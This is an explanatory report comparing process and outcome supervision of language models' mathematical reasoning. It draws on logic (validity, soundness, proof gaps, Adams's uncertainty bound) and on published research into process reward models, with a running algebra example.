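# Must every step be valid? Process and outcome supervision of model reasoning

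## What do validity, soundness, process supervision and outcome supervision mean?

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) as it works through a problem in writing. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. Researchers have compared the two mostly on mathematics, where a program can easily check a final number against an answer key, but judging the steps takes a skilled reader or a special checking program.

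In logic, a derivation is correct only if every step is correct. Language models often reach right answers through reasoning that doesn't meet this requirement. Yet most reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for reasoning rewards only the outcome, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026).

### Arguments and derivations

In logic, an argument has premises, which are the claims it starts from, and a conclusion. It is valid if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. All three claims are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises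 are all true, so its conclusion is also true.

A true conclusion does not show that the argument for it was good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of arguing that every pope lives at the Vatican, that John Paul II lives there, and that he is therefore a pope. It counts all three statements as true and the argument as invalid. The same pattern leads from "all basketballs are round" and "the Earth is round" to "the Earth is a basketball". A grader who looked only at conclusions would accept the first argument and reject the second, though the reasoning is identical.

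Validity also requires more than good evidence. If every swan observed so far has been white, the next swan is probably white, but it may be black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* uses this example to distinguish inductive support, which makes a conclusion likely, from deductive validity, which allows no exceptions. The steps in mathematical working are meant to be deductively valid.

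A bare argument consists only of premises and a conclusion, and it is often far from obvious whether the conclusion follows. A derivation is a sequence of steps offered to show that it does. Each step applies a rule of inference, which is a fixed pattern for passing from some claims to a further one. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets us infer Q from "if P then Q" and P. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, a deductive system is correct only if its rules correspond to intuitively valid principles of inference. The steps are small so that a reader who cannot see at a glance that the conclusion follows can still see that each line does.

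### A worked example

The running example is a short algebra problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. The paper reproduces the screen on which people graded a model's solutions line by line. The problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that is equivalent to 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution on the screen stops at 5x = 6x − 14, one line short of the answer.

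| Step | Relies on | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x. | Nothing | It only introduces a name. |
| 2. The denominator is 3x − 7. | Step 1 and the first fact in the problem | "7 less than 3 times the numerator" |
| 3. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | Steps 1 and 2 and the second fact | A fraction is its numerator over its denominator. |
| 4. 5x = 2(3x − 7) | Step 3 | Multiply both sides by 5(3x − 7), which is not zero because no fraction has denominator zero. |
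| 5. 5x = 6x − 14 | Step 4 | Multiply out the bracket. |
| 6. x = 14 | Step 5 | Subtract 5x from both sides, then add 14. |

The derivation shows that if such a fraction exists, its numerator must be 14. Putting 14 back into the problem gives a denominator of 35, and 14/35 is 2/5, so the fraction does exist.

The premises are the two facts that the problem states. Step 4 also depends on laws of arithmetic that nobody writes down. The inference "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, therefore Peter is Greg's cousin" has an unstated premise too. It is safe, but its safety depends on what "cousin" means and not on the form of the sentences. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many logicians decline to call it deductively valid as it stands. Adding the premise that a mother's brother's son is a cousin makes the inference valid. A human grader supplies the laws of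 arithmetic from memory. A formal proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, must have them in its library.

Validity and soundness apply to single steps as well as to whole arguments. A step is valid if its claim follows from the claims it relies on, whether or not those are true. A step is sound if it is valid, relies only on the given premises and earlier sound steps, and states them correctly. (Logicians would say "true" premises, but I use "given" because a word problem stipulates its facts.) All six steps in the table are sound. If the solver had forgotten to double the 7 and written 5x = 6x − 7 at step 5, the last line would read x = 7. That line would be valid, because x = 7 follows from 5x = 6x − 7, but it would not be sound. It would be a propagated error, meaning a false or unsupported claim validly derived from an earlier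 mistake. Two graders who disagree about whether to mark the last line wrong may agree on all the algebra and differ only because one is grading validity and the other soundness.

Suppose two judges grade the correct solution. One checks only that the final answer, 14, matches the answer key, so any other text ending in 14 would earn the same mark. The other assesses each of the six claims separately. Lightman and colleagues had graders assess steps in this way, using three labels: neutral for a step that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive for one that also makes progress towards the solution, and negative for everything else. The labels therefore reflect usefulness as well as correctness. The graders knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because the researchers wanted to avoid biasing them towards one route.

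### Models, verifiers and rewards

A model's chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. The six lines of the table would be one, though real chains are often far longer. The model writes the chain piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, including any mistakes.

A verifier is any model or program that judges a solution or its steps. A script that compares a number with an answer key is a verifier, and so is Lean. When no such program is adequate, developers train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a score instead of text. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. Usage varies, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison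 from the AI laboratory DeepMind, uses "verifier" as another name for a reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next step from the problem and the steps so far. For mathematics, the reward conventionally depends on whether the final answer matches the reference answer. If the policy writes the six lines above, it receives its reward at the end, and the reward doesn't indicate which lines contributed to the correct answer.

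Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, writes the two kinds of supervision out formally. Let τ stand for the whole chain, let R be 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let each step have a label r that is 1 if the step is valid and 0 otherwise. Under outcome supervision the learner receives pairs (τ, R). Under process supervision it receives the labels as well. For the correct solution that means

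- outcome supervision: (τ, 1)
- process supervision: (τ, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), six labels for the steps and a seventh for the result.

The chain is fully readable under both process and outcome supervision, but outcome supervision provides no labels for the individual steps. Partial supervision falls between the two, with a label at every k-th step.

For the flawed solution, outcome supervision gives (τ, 0). Process supervision labels each of the first four steps 1 and labels step 5, which contains the slip, 0. Step 6 should get 1 if the label means "valid" and 0 if it means "sound", so the label needs a careful definition. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, which gives step 6 a 0. Lightman and colleagues avoided the choice by supervising only up to the first incorrect step.

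That decision also let them say exactly how much more information process supervision provides. For a wrong solution, both kinds of supervision show that there is a mistake, but only process supervision shows where it is. For a correct solution, they wrote, both show that every step is right. The claim about correct solutions holds only if wrong steps never lead to right answers. A solution with the correct final answer and at least one invalid or unsupported step is called a false positive solution, and Lightman and colleagues warn that automatic answer-checking misgrades such solutions.

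The terms "process supervision" and "outcome supervision" describe where the feedback attaches, not what a model learns from it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, judged a final answer. In its chain of thought, the model identified an erroneous step in the solution and rejected the answer for that reason. Rewarding a model for correct verdicts on answers can therefore strengthen its checking of steps, even though nobody has labelled the steps.

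### Three uses of step feedback

Papers on process supervision use feedback on individual steps to train a reward model, train the policy, or evaluate finished solutions. A result about one use may not hold for the others.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* used human labels to train a process reward model (PRM). The generator, the model that wrote the solutions, received no reinforcement learning. To test the PRM, the researchers had it rank many solutions to each problem and checked the final answer of the top-ranked one. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), instead describes a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and says that the method directly trains the model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. The experiment trained a model to recognise such reasoning, and the paper set aside whether a policy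 would learn to produce it from the PRM's scores.

Uesato and colleagues did train the policy. In one arm of their study, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, which counts as process-based because the target includes every step. In another, the policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, a PRM picked the one with the highest score, and the procedure repeated until the solution was complete. The policy then trained on the resulting solutions. More recently, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) used deterministic checks of the model's intermediate claims as the training signal instead of a learned scorer. The source of the step feedback evidently matters, because when the researchers trained the same model on another language model's scores, it often wrote informal, thinking-out-loud text. They suspect that the scoring model mistook a self-questioning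 style for careful reasoning.

Evaluators can mark the steps in finished solutions regardless of how the model was trained. Uesato and colleagues summarised such marks in the trace error rate, which is the share of solutions with correct answers that contain at least one incorrect step. Because the measure covers only solutions that an answer key would pass, it captures the mistakes that answer-checking misses. They applied it to models trained on answers alone and to models trained on steps. For each model, human annotators read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems.

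*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which developers collect step data and train a PRM on it. They then use the PRM to rank solutions, guide a search or train a policy, and gather better data from the results.

### Why the steps matter

Step labels are expensive. Emadi says they require either a human expert to evaluate every step or a formal verifier to check each inference. The training set for *Let's Verify Step by Step* contains about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. If a script can check the answer for free, researchers need a reason to pay for step labels.

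Many tasks have no short answer to check. Proofs are the clearest example, because the problem states the conclusion and a checker who read only the last line would pass every attempt that repeated it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final-answer rewards still frequently write invalid proofs and often accept flawed proofs as valid. Their remedy was a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds and assigns a score of 1, 0.5 or 0, which serves as the reward for a proof-writing model. This fits neither definition neatly, because the whole proof gets a single mark, as in outcome supervision, but the mark depends on the steps. Lightman and colleagues had already expected that easily checked answers would be missing in domains more complex than competition mathematics.

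People also use the steps themselves. In teaching, as Uesato and colleagues point out, an answer without an understandable explanation may confuse more than it explains. A tutoring program can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but it has no equally easy way to discard one that reaches the correct answer, 14, through a bad step. A student who learns the method from that solution will repeat the bad step in the next problem.

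## Must every step be valid for an argument to be valid?

A derivation is correct only if every step it needs is valid, but the argument from the premises to the conclusion can be valid even when the derivation is wrong. In the algebra problem from the previous section, the two facts about the fraction imply that the numerator is 14, even if a student makes a mistake in deriving it.

### Valid steps make a valid argument

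Take a derivation with steps 1 to n, where step n is the conclusion. If every step is valid and relies only on the premises and earlier steps, then the conclusion follows from the premises. To prove this by induction, we consider any situation in which all the premises are true, and show that step 1 is true and that each later step is true if all the steps before it are.

1. Step 1 has no earlier steps to rely on. It follows from the premises alone, so it is true in this situation.
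2. Suppose steps 1 to k − 1 are all true in it. Step k follows from the premises and some of those steps, so step k is true too.
3. Every step up to n is therefore true, including the conclusion.

Nothing in the proof depended on which situation we picked. The conclusion is true whenever the premises are, so the argument is valid.

The same reasoning shows where a faulty derivation goes wrong. If it contains unsound steps, one of them comes first, and every earlier step is sound. The fault must lie in that first unsound step, while later steps may merely propagate the error. Lightman and colleagues stopped supervising at the first incorrect step, and this reasoning gives that point a clear logical meaning. However, the proof requires every step to be valid without exception. If each step is only very likely to be right, the truth of the first k − 1 steps no longer guarantees the truth of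 step k.

### A valid argument can have a bad derivation

The converse is false, because a valid argument can contain invalid steps. Here are four ways to reach x = 14 in the running example with something wrong along the way.

- After step 3, the solver remarks that the denominator is a multiple of 5 and must therefore end in 5. Multiples of 5 can also end in 0, so the inference is invalid. Nothing later uses the remark.
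- At step 5 the solver writes 5x = 6x − 7, notices that the 7 needed doubling, and replaces the line with 5x = 6x − 14 before going on.
- At step 5 the solver writes 5x = 6x + 14, which has the wrong sign. This gives x = −14, but the solver loses the minus sign and writes x = 14.
- After step 3, the solver says that the denominator is a multiple of 5, so it is 35, so 3x − 7 = 35 and x = 14. The problem does force the denominator to be 35. Being a multiple of 5 does not, since 40 is a multiple of 5 as well.

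If we delete the remark about the last digit, or the withdrawn equation, a correct derivation remains, but deleting the two sign errors would leave nothing to connect step 4 to the answer. The leap to 35 is just as damaging, yet a grader who checked only whether each line was true would pass that solution, because every line in it is true.

In 1734, George Berkeley objected that mathematicians using the new calculus reached true results through errors that cancelled out. They arrived at truth "by virtue of a twofold mistake", but not at science, as quoted in SJ Dictionary Sources' *Authority Cited*.

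### Which steps the conclusion rests on

A dependency graph makes the condition exact. It has a node for each premise and each step, and an arrow from each claim to every step that relies on it. This is the graph for the correct solution with the stray remark added:

```
           Step 1 -----+  Fact 2
             |         |  |
             v         v  v
Fact 1 --> Step 2 --> Step 3 --> Step 4 --> Step 5 --> Step 6 (x = 14)
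                        |
                        +--> Remark: the denominator ends in 5
```

The conclusion depends on every node that has a path of arrows leading to it. A derivation is correct if all of those steps are valid and rely only on premises and earlier steps. The same induction proof works here, because anything such a step relies on also has a path to the conclusion. If a solver derives the same answer by two separate routes, only one of them needs to be correct.

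*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defines a graph of this kind for a model's chain of thought. The graph links each step to a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, is enough to derive it. Steps with a path to the answer are "answer-reaching" and the rest are "off-path". The paper uses the graph to compare the support shown in a text with what the model's predictions depend on. The definition needs a change before it can be used for grading, because an invalid step may not follow from any set of earlier steps and would then have no links to them. The two sign errors cause another problem. Since x = 14 follows from step 4, a graph that shows only which steps are sufficient could link step 4 directly to the answer and leave both errors off the path. For grading, the arrows have to show what the solver relied on, whether valid or not.

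### Search and argument in a model's chain

A solver could find the numerator with no algebra, by trying 10, 12 and 14 in turn. They give 10/23, 12/29 and 14/35, and the last of these equals 2/5. Nothing justified trying 10 or 12, and nothing needed to. The argument lies entirely in the final calculation, which proves that 14 works. (It takes the algebra to prove that no other number does.)

Reasoning models, which developers train to work at length before answering, write chains that mix this sort of search with argument. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 chains from five models as graphs, using language models to draw the arrows and judge the steps. In the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no path to a final answer. The rest fed into an answer, which was sometimes correct.

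The researchers read 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 12 cases the model had abandoned the approach, and in 10 it had noticed and corrected the mistake. Three errors followed from an assumption the model later rejected, and two were irrelevant facts. In the last three cases the graph was missing an arrow, so the error may have mattered after all.

These figures are approximate. When the researchers reviewed 153 steps that the judge had marked wrong, they thought 30 were not errors. The main finding seems more reliable, because for one model's competition mathematics the unused share hardly changed (89.3% against 89.7%) when a different language model did the labelling. The finding does not necessarily hold for models without this training. On the same problems, the share was 33.7% for one such model, Qwen2.5-32B, and 90.0% for another, DeepSeek-V3.

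A grader who requires every sentence of such a chain to be valid will therefore reject many correct derivations. But finding the derivation inside the chain takes judgement, because models don't always say when they have given up on an approach. *ARBOR* (2026) tracked returns to "dead regions", parts of a search from which no correct solution is reachable, and found that most were to regions the model had never closed. Revision can also be a bad sign in itself. In 6,000 chains from the small model Qwen3-8B, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that those ending in a wrong answer had more revision and more late bursts of it.

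### Why a step cannot be judged by its own sentence

The induction proof treated every step as a plain assertion, but proofs also contain lines that are asserted only temporarily. To prove that there is no largest even number, suppose that N is the largest. Then N + 2 is even and larger than N, which contradicts the supposition. The line "N is the largest even number" is false, and a grader who saw it alone would mark it wrong, but it is a proper step because the proof introduces it only to refute it.

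Logicians handle this with scope. An assumption opens a stretch of the derivation in which every line holds only on that assumption. A closing step then draws a conclusion that no longer depends on it. The induction proof still works if we read each line as "this is true whenever the premises and the assumptions still open here are true". If the premises and the assumption together lead to a contradiction, no situation makes them all true, so the assumption is false in every situation where the premises are true. After the closing step, the lines inside the stretch can no longer be used. A solver can use "N + 2 is larger than every even number" while the assumption is open, but citing it afterwards is an invalid step.

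Case analysis makes a separate assumption in each case. To show that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a solver can first assume that n is even, then assume that n is odd. These assumptions don't contradict each other because each applies only within its own case. The final step, which concludes that the result holds for every n, is valid only if the cases cover every whole number. If the solver had split the numbers into positive and negative, the final step would be invalid even if the reasoning in both cases were valid, because neither case includes zero.

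Universal generalization is the step from one instance to all instances. A solver who has proved something about n may conclude it for every whole number only if n was arbitrary, meaning that no premise or open assumption mentions n. Suppose a proof begins "let n be even", shows that n² is even, and ends by saying that n was arbitrary, so the result holds for every whole number. The same last sentence could correctly end another proof, but it is wrong here because this proof assumed that n is even.

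Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction in their graphs of models' reasoning, and 2,514 in which a model worked through alternatives one at a time. They argue that graders should treat falsehoods that follow from a deliberate assumption differently from ordinary errors. Their own judge may have lacked some of the context it needed to do this, because it was given only the earlier steps within two arrows of the step it was judging, and an open assumption can lie much further back.

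### Circles, and rules that nobody can write down

An argument can be circular even if each step is valid. A solver might say that the denominator is 35 because the numerator is 14 and 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, then say that the numerator is 14 because the denominator is 35 and (35 + 7)/3 = 14. Both steps are valid because each claim follows from the other and the first fact in the problem. The same reasoning would support a numerator of 10 and a denominator of 23.

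The induction proof rules out circular reasoning by requiring steps to rely only on earlier steps, since in a circle some claim must rely on a later one. Liu and colleagues assume that their graphs contain no circles, because a model writes from left to right and can use only what it has already written. A solver can still follow that order and take the conclusion as a premise. "P, therefore P" is valid, and if P is true it is also sound, but nobody who doubted the conclusion would grant the premise. For a word problem, a grader can catch this by comparing the premises with the problem statement.

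A different difficulty arises if we ask solvers to write down everything that their steps use. The inference about Peter and Greg in the previous section became valid once we added the missing premise about cousins. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed that this remedy has a limit. Achilles has two premises from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
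- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to grant this as a further premise, C. The Tortoise does, but still asks why he must accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and after that a premise E. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written down more than a thousand premises and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

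Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual moral that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as premises. Someone has to apply a rule for it to have any effect. If the rule is only written down as another premise, a further rule is needed to get from it to the conclusion. A grader who keeps asking a solver to state the principle behind each step will therefore never finish. At some point the grader must see that a step follows, or use a program that applies fixed rules.

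### Does a gap count as an invalid step?

Human mathematicians leave out steps on purpose, so their written proofs fall well short of derivations by fixed rules. Suppose a solver writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and then "so x = 14". The same text could contain any of three kinds of gap, which the philosopher Don Fallis distinguished in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003). The gap is inferential if the solver has in mind a line of reasoning that is not a proof. It is enthymematic if the solver has a good proof in mind but has not written all of it. It is untraversed if the solver has never tried to verify directly that each claim follows by basic steps.

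Under the definition in this report, the jump is valid, because x = 14 does follow from the equation. That is correct for this step, but the definition accepts too much, as Yacin Hamami shows in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. He tests the idea that a step is valid if someone *could* derive its claim formally from what comes before. The prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers, has a formal proof, so by that standard a "proof" that stated only the axioms and then the theorem would contain no gap. Requiring that someone *has* written the formal derivation is too strict, because almost every ordinary proof would then be full of gaps. A compromise would accept steps that someone could formalise routinely, but Hamami observes that formalising an existing proof is almost never routine.

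He prefers an account from the logician Dag Prawitz, who treats an inference as an operation on grounds for the premises. The inference is valid if the operation produces a ground for the conclusion. This deals well with the leap to 35 in the earlier example. The claim is true and the problem implies it, but knowing that a number is a multiple of 5 gives no ground for thinking that it is 35. The account also explains what is wrong with the one-line proof of the prime number theorem, since mathematicians have no accepted operation that gets from the axioms to the theorem in a single step.

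A gap that someone could fill is therefore not an invalid step, but it may still be a defect in the derivation. It is a defect if the intended reader can't see from the text that the claim follows, so the same gap may be acceptable for one reader and not for another. In practice, referees decide which gaps are acceptable. *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (Andersen, 2020) found from interviews with mathematicians that refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds reach print. Standards also change. For some two thousand years, Euclid's readers accepted inferences from diagrams, which mathematicians now count as gaps.

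Philosophers disagree about why proofs with gaps deserve trust. Jody Azzouni argues that an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) describes his view as follows. A proof convinces mathematicians that a derivation exists without necessarily encoding it, and this is why they agree so widely about which proofs are correct. *Interpreting Naproche* (Carl and Koepke) describes a program that automatically turns simple proofs in ordinary language into formal derivations. This gives Azzouni's view some support, although simple proofs are the easy case.

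Fenner Tanswell objects that a single informal proof can correspond to many formal ones in different systems, so it is unclear which of them the informal proof indicates. Larvor (2016), in *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, raises a problem much like the Tortoise's. If a proof works by showing that a suitable derivation exists, the existence of that derivation is itself a mathematical conclusion, and we still need to know how the proof establishes it.

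De Toffoli (2020), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, accepts that a proof must be formalisable but adds that it must also be shareable, meaning people with the right training could grasp it from a written or spoken version. She imagines extraterrestrials for whom Fermat's Last Theorem is one easy step from the axioms. They might reason flawlessly, but they could not share the result with us as a proof. Her condition rules out the one-line proof of the prime number theorem for the same reason.

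### A true conclusion without a warrant

A derivation is supposed to give a warrant for its conclusion, a reason to accept it that anyone who follows the steps can share. The conclusion can be true even when the warrant is missing. De Toffoli's example is Dehn's lemma, a result about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces. Max Dehn published an argument for it in 1910, Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in 1929, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved it in 1957. The lemma was true all along, and mathematicians had used it before 1957 to prove many other results. Those results were propagated errors, even if all their own steps were valid, because they relied on a lemma that had not been proved. The 1957 proof supplied the missing support, and their own proofs did not have to change.

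Whether Dehn was justified in believing his lemma before 1929 is a separate question. *Mathematical Justification without Proof* (De Toffoli, 2025) argues that a flawed argument can justify belief. Its main case is Alfred Kempe, who published a careful argument in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. The argument stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a counterexample to one of its subcases. De Toffoli compares Kempe with two invented mathematicians who believe the same theorem because of a sloppy argument. Mr. Absent is careless, and Ms. Acid is normally meticulous but a rival has drugged her. If only a genuine proof can justify a mathematical belief, all three are equally unjustified, and De Toffoli thinks this misses an obvious difference.

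A defender of the stricter view can reply that Kempe's belief was excusable but not justified. De Toffoli answers that Kempe did more than avoid blame, since his work was exemplary and other mathematicians had checked it. She adds that the stricter view threatens to imply that almost no one before the late nineteenth century had justified mathematical beliefs. Weatherall and Wolfson go further in separating a proof's value from its correctness. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics, and that some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable. Kempe's would be an example, since the eventual proof of the four-colour theorem used his ideas.

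These arguments concern what Kempe was entitled to believe and what others could learn from him. They do not make his derivation valid, because it depended on the subcase that Heawood refuted.

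## Are approximately valid steps enough?

Nearly valid steps are enough for a short derivation, and for a long one if something corrects the mistakes along the way. Without correction, risk builds up from step to step, and the way it builds up depends on what is "approximate" about the steps. The phrase can mean at least three things:

- The step is probably correct. A solver who multiplies out brackets gets it right 99 times in 100.
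- The premises make the claim likely without guaranteeing it, as when we infer that a bird can fly because most birds can.
- The claim holds up to a small numerical error, as when a solver writes 0.333 for 1/3.

Logicians have also studied a simpler case, in which every step is valid and only the premises are in doubt. We describe their main result first because it extends to steps that are probably correct.

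### Valid steps from uncertain premises

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, imagines a student, John, who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He meets Bright, who is rushing off to an appointment elsewhere, and infers that Dullard will give the lecture. His argument is valid, but the notice could be wrong and Bright could be lying. If John is 99% sure of each premise, he should be at least 98% sure of the conclusion.

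The 98% comes from a theorem that philosophers associate with Ernest Adams. Let the uncertainty of a claim, u, be the probability that it is false. If the premises A₁ to Aₙ entail C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

The proof is short.

1. Because the argument is valid, C is false only in situations where at least one premise is false.
2. The probability that C is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
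3. That probability is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate uncertainties. The sum can only be too high, because it counts a situation with two false premises twice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) attributes the theorem to Patrick Suppes, and Edgington credits Adams with first recognising its importance.

A few nearly certain premises thus give a nearly certain conclusion, but many may not. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket will very probably lose. Together, the million claims that each particular ticket will lose entail that no ticket will win, which is false. Adams and Levine note that such examples need a large number of premises.

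In general, no tighter bound than the sum is possible. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion exactly as uncertain as the sum. When the argument doesn't need every premise, Adams has a tighter bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four premises p, q, r and s, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. The conclusion is "p, and either q or r". The sum is 9/11. But s is irrelevant, so its uncertainty is left out, and either q or r is enough, so each of their uncertainties is halved. The uncertainty of the conclusion is therefore at most 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 3/11. The dependency graphs in the previous section also allowed for off-path steps and for second routes to a claim.

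### Steps that are probably correct

To apply the theorem to fallible steps, let Eₖ be the claim that step k is true if everything it relies on is true. The induction proof in the previous section shows that the premises and E₁ to Eₙ together entail the conclusion. If the premises are certain and each Eₖ has a probability of at most ε of being false, then by Adams's theorem the conclusion has a probability of at most nε of being false. This is called the union bound, and it holds whether or not the mistakes are independent.

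If the mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, we can instead multiply the probabilities that each step is correct. When each step has probability ε of being wrong, all n steps are correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The table gives the probability that every step is correct under both rules. In each cell, the first figure is the minimum that the union bound guarantees, and the second assumes independence.

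| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% / 90.4% | 0% / 36.6% | 0% / 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% / 99.0% | 90% / 90.5% | 0% / 36.8% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% / 99.5% | 95% / 95.1% | 50% / 60.6% |

A solver that is 99% accurate on each step completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it must be about 99.95% accurate on each step, whichever rule we use.

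Real mistakes are rarely independent, and dependence can raise or lower the share of flawless attempts. Suppose a solver gets each of 100 steps wrong 1% of the time. If all the mistakes fall in one attempt out of 100, then 99% of attempts are flawless. But the error rate at each step would be the same if every attempt contained exactly one mistake, in a place that varied from attempt to attempt, and then no attempt would be flawless.

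A flawed derivation, like the one with two sign errors in the previous section, can still end in a true conclusion, so right answers may be more common than flawless derivations. Developers who multiply a PRM's step scores to score a whole solution are using the product rule to estimate the chance that every step is correct.

### Likely support does not chain

Suppose we know that an animal is a penguin. Penguins are birds, so it is a bird. Most birds can fly, so it can probably fly. The first step is certain and the second looks reasonable, but no penguin can fly. The second step fails because "most birds can fly" describes birds in general, and we already knew that this one belongs to a group that is an exception.

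B can be certain given A, and C very likely given B, even though C is impossible given A. Two such steps can therefore lead from a certain premise to a false conclusion, whereas under the union bound the risk of error builds up gradually.

Edgington gives two examples. Before a test, you give Mary a 90% chance of outscoring John, and John an 80% chance of outscoring Sue. To be consistent, you must then give Mary at least a 70% chance of outscoring Sue. But if the three are playing a tennis tournament, and you give Mary a 90% chance of beating John and John an 80% chance of beating Sue, you can consistently give Mary no chance of beating Sue. Adams's theorem applies only to the first argument, which is valid because Mary must outscore Sue if she outscores John and John outscores Sue. In tennis, Mary can beat John and still lose to Sue, even if John beats Sue.

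If a claim follows deductively from some premises, it still follows whatever else we learn, so a valid step can't fail the way the penguin inference did. A grader can therefore check whether a step is valid by looking only at the lines it relies on. To judge whether a step is likely, the grader has to consider everything established so far.

The repair is to do exactly that, and to judge how probable each claim is given all the earlier ones. With every probability taken given the premises,

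P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

This equation is exact and doesn't assume independence. Each factor is the probability of the first k claims divided by the probability of the first k − 1, so everything cancels except the probability of all n. In the penguin example, the last factor is the probability that a bird can fly given that it is a penguin, which is zero, so the product is zero too. If three claims each have a probability of 0.9 given the claims before them, the probability that all three are true is 0.729, and the last claim is at least that probable. ARES, a method for checking model reasoning, relies on this kind of conditioning.

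The equation also reduces to the product rule, (1 − ε)ⁿ, whenever each step has a probability of 1 − ε of being correct *given that all earlier steps were correct*. A solver's average accuracy over all steps, including those that come after mistakes, may differ from 1 − ε.

### Errors that grow in size

A numerical error has a size as well as a probability. If a shopkeeper adds up 100 prices after rounding each to the nearest penny, each price is off by at most half a penny and the total by at most 50 pence. The maximum error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

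Other calculations magnify earlier errors. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error of up to δ. After n steps the error can reach δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). If L is 1, this is nδ, as with the prices. If L is 2 and δ is 0.001, the error can reach about 1 after 10 steps and about 1,000 after 20. If L is a half, each step halves the existing error, so the total never reaches 2δ.

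Small errors can grow even in the short algebra problem from the first section. If the fraction equals r instead of 2/5, the same steps give x = 7r/(3r − 1). At r = 0.4 this is 14, but at r = 0.39 it is about 16.06. An error of 0.01 in the fraction causes an error of more than 2 in the answer because the solver divides by 3r − 1, which is small. A grader who accepted 0.39 as close enough would be making a serious mistake.

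Numerical approximation is the easiest kind of approximation to make rigorous. A solver can replace the false claim "π = 3.14" with the true claim "π lies between 3.14 and 3.15" and reason from it by valid steps. The imprecision is then part of the claim, so the inference no longer has to be approximate.

### Does a long proof justify its conclusion?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (book 1, part 4, section 1), David Hume observed that people can make mistakes in applying the rules of mathematics, even though the rules themselves are certain. He concluded that "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Philosophers now discuss this problem in terms of closure, the principle that if you competently deduce something from what you know, you know that too. A parallel principle covers justified belief.

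The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, is a problem for both principles. An author has good reason to believe each statement in her book. She also has good reason to think that the book contains a mistake, and says so in the preface. If closure held for any number of premises, she could combine her statements and be justified in believing that the book has no mistakes.

One response is to accept closure only for deductions from a single premise. Adams's theorem allows risk to add up across many premises, but a deduction from one premise adds no risk, because if P entails Q, then Q is at least as probable as P.

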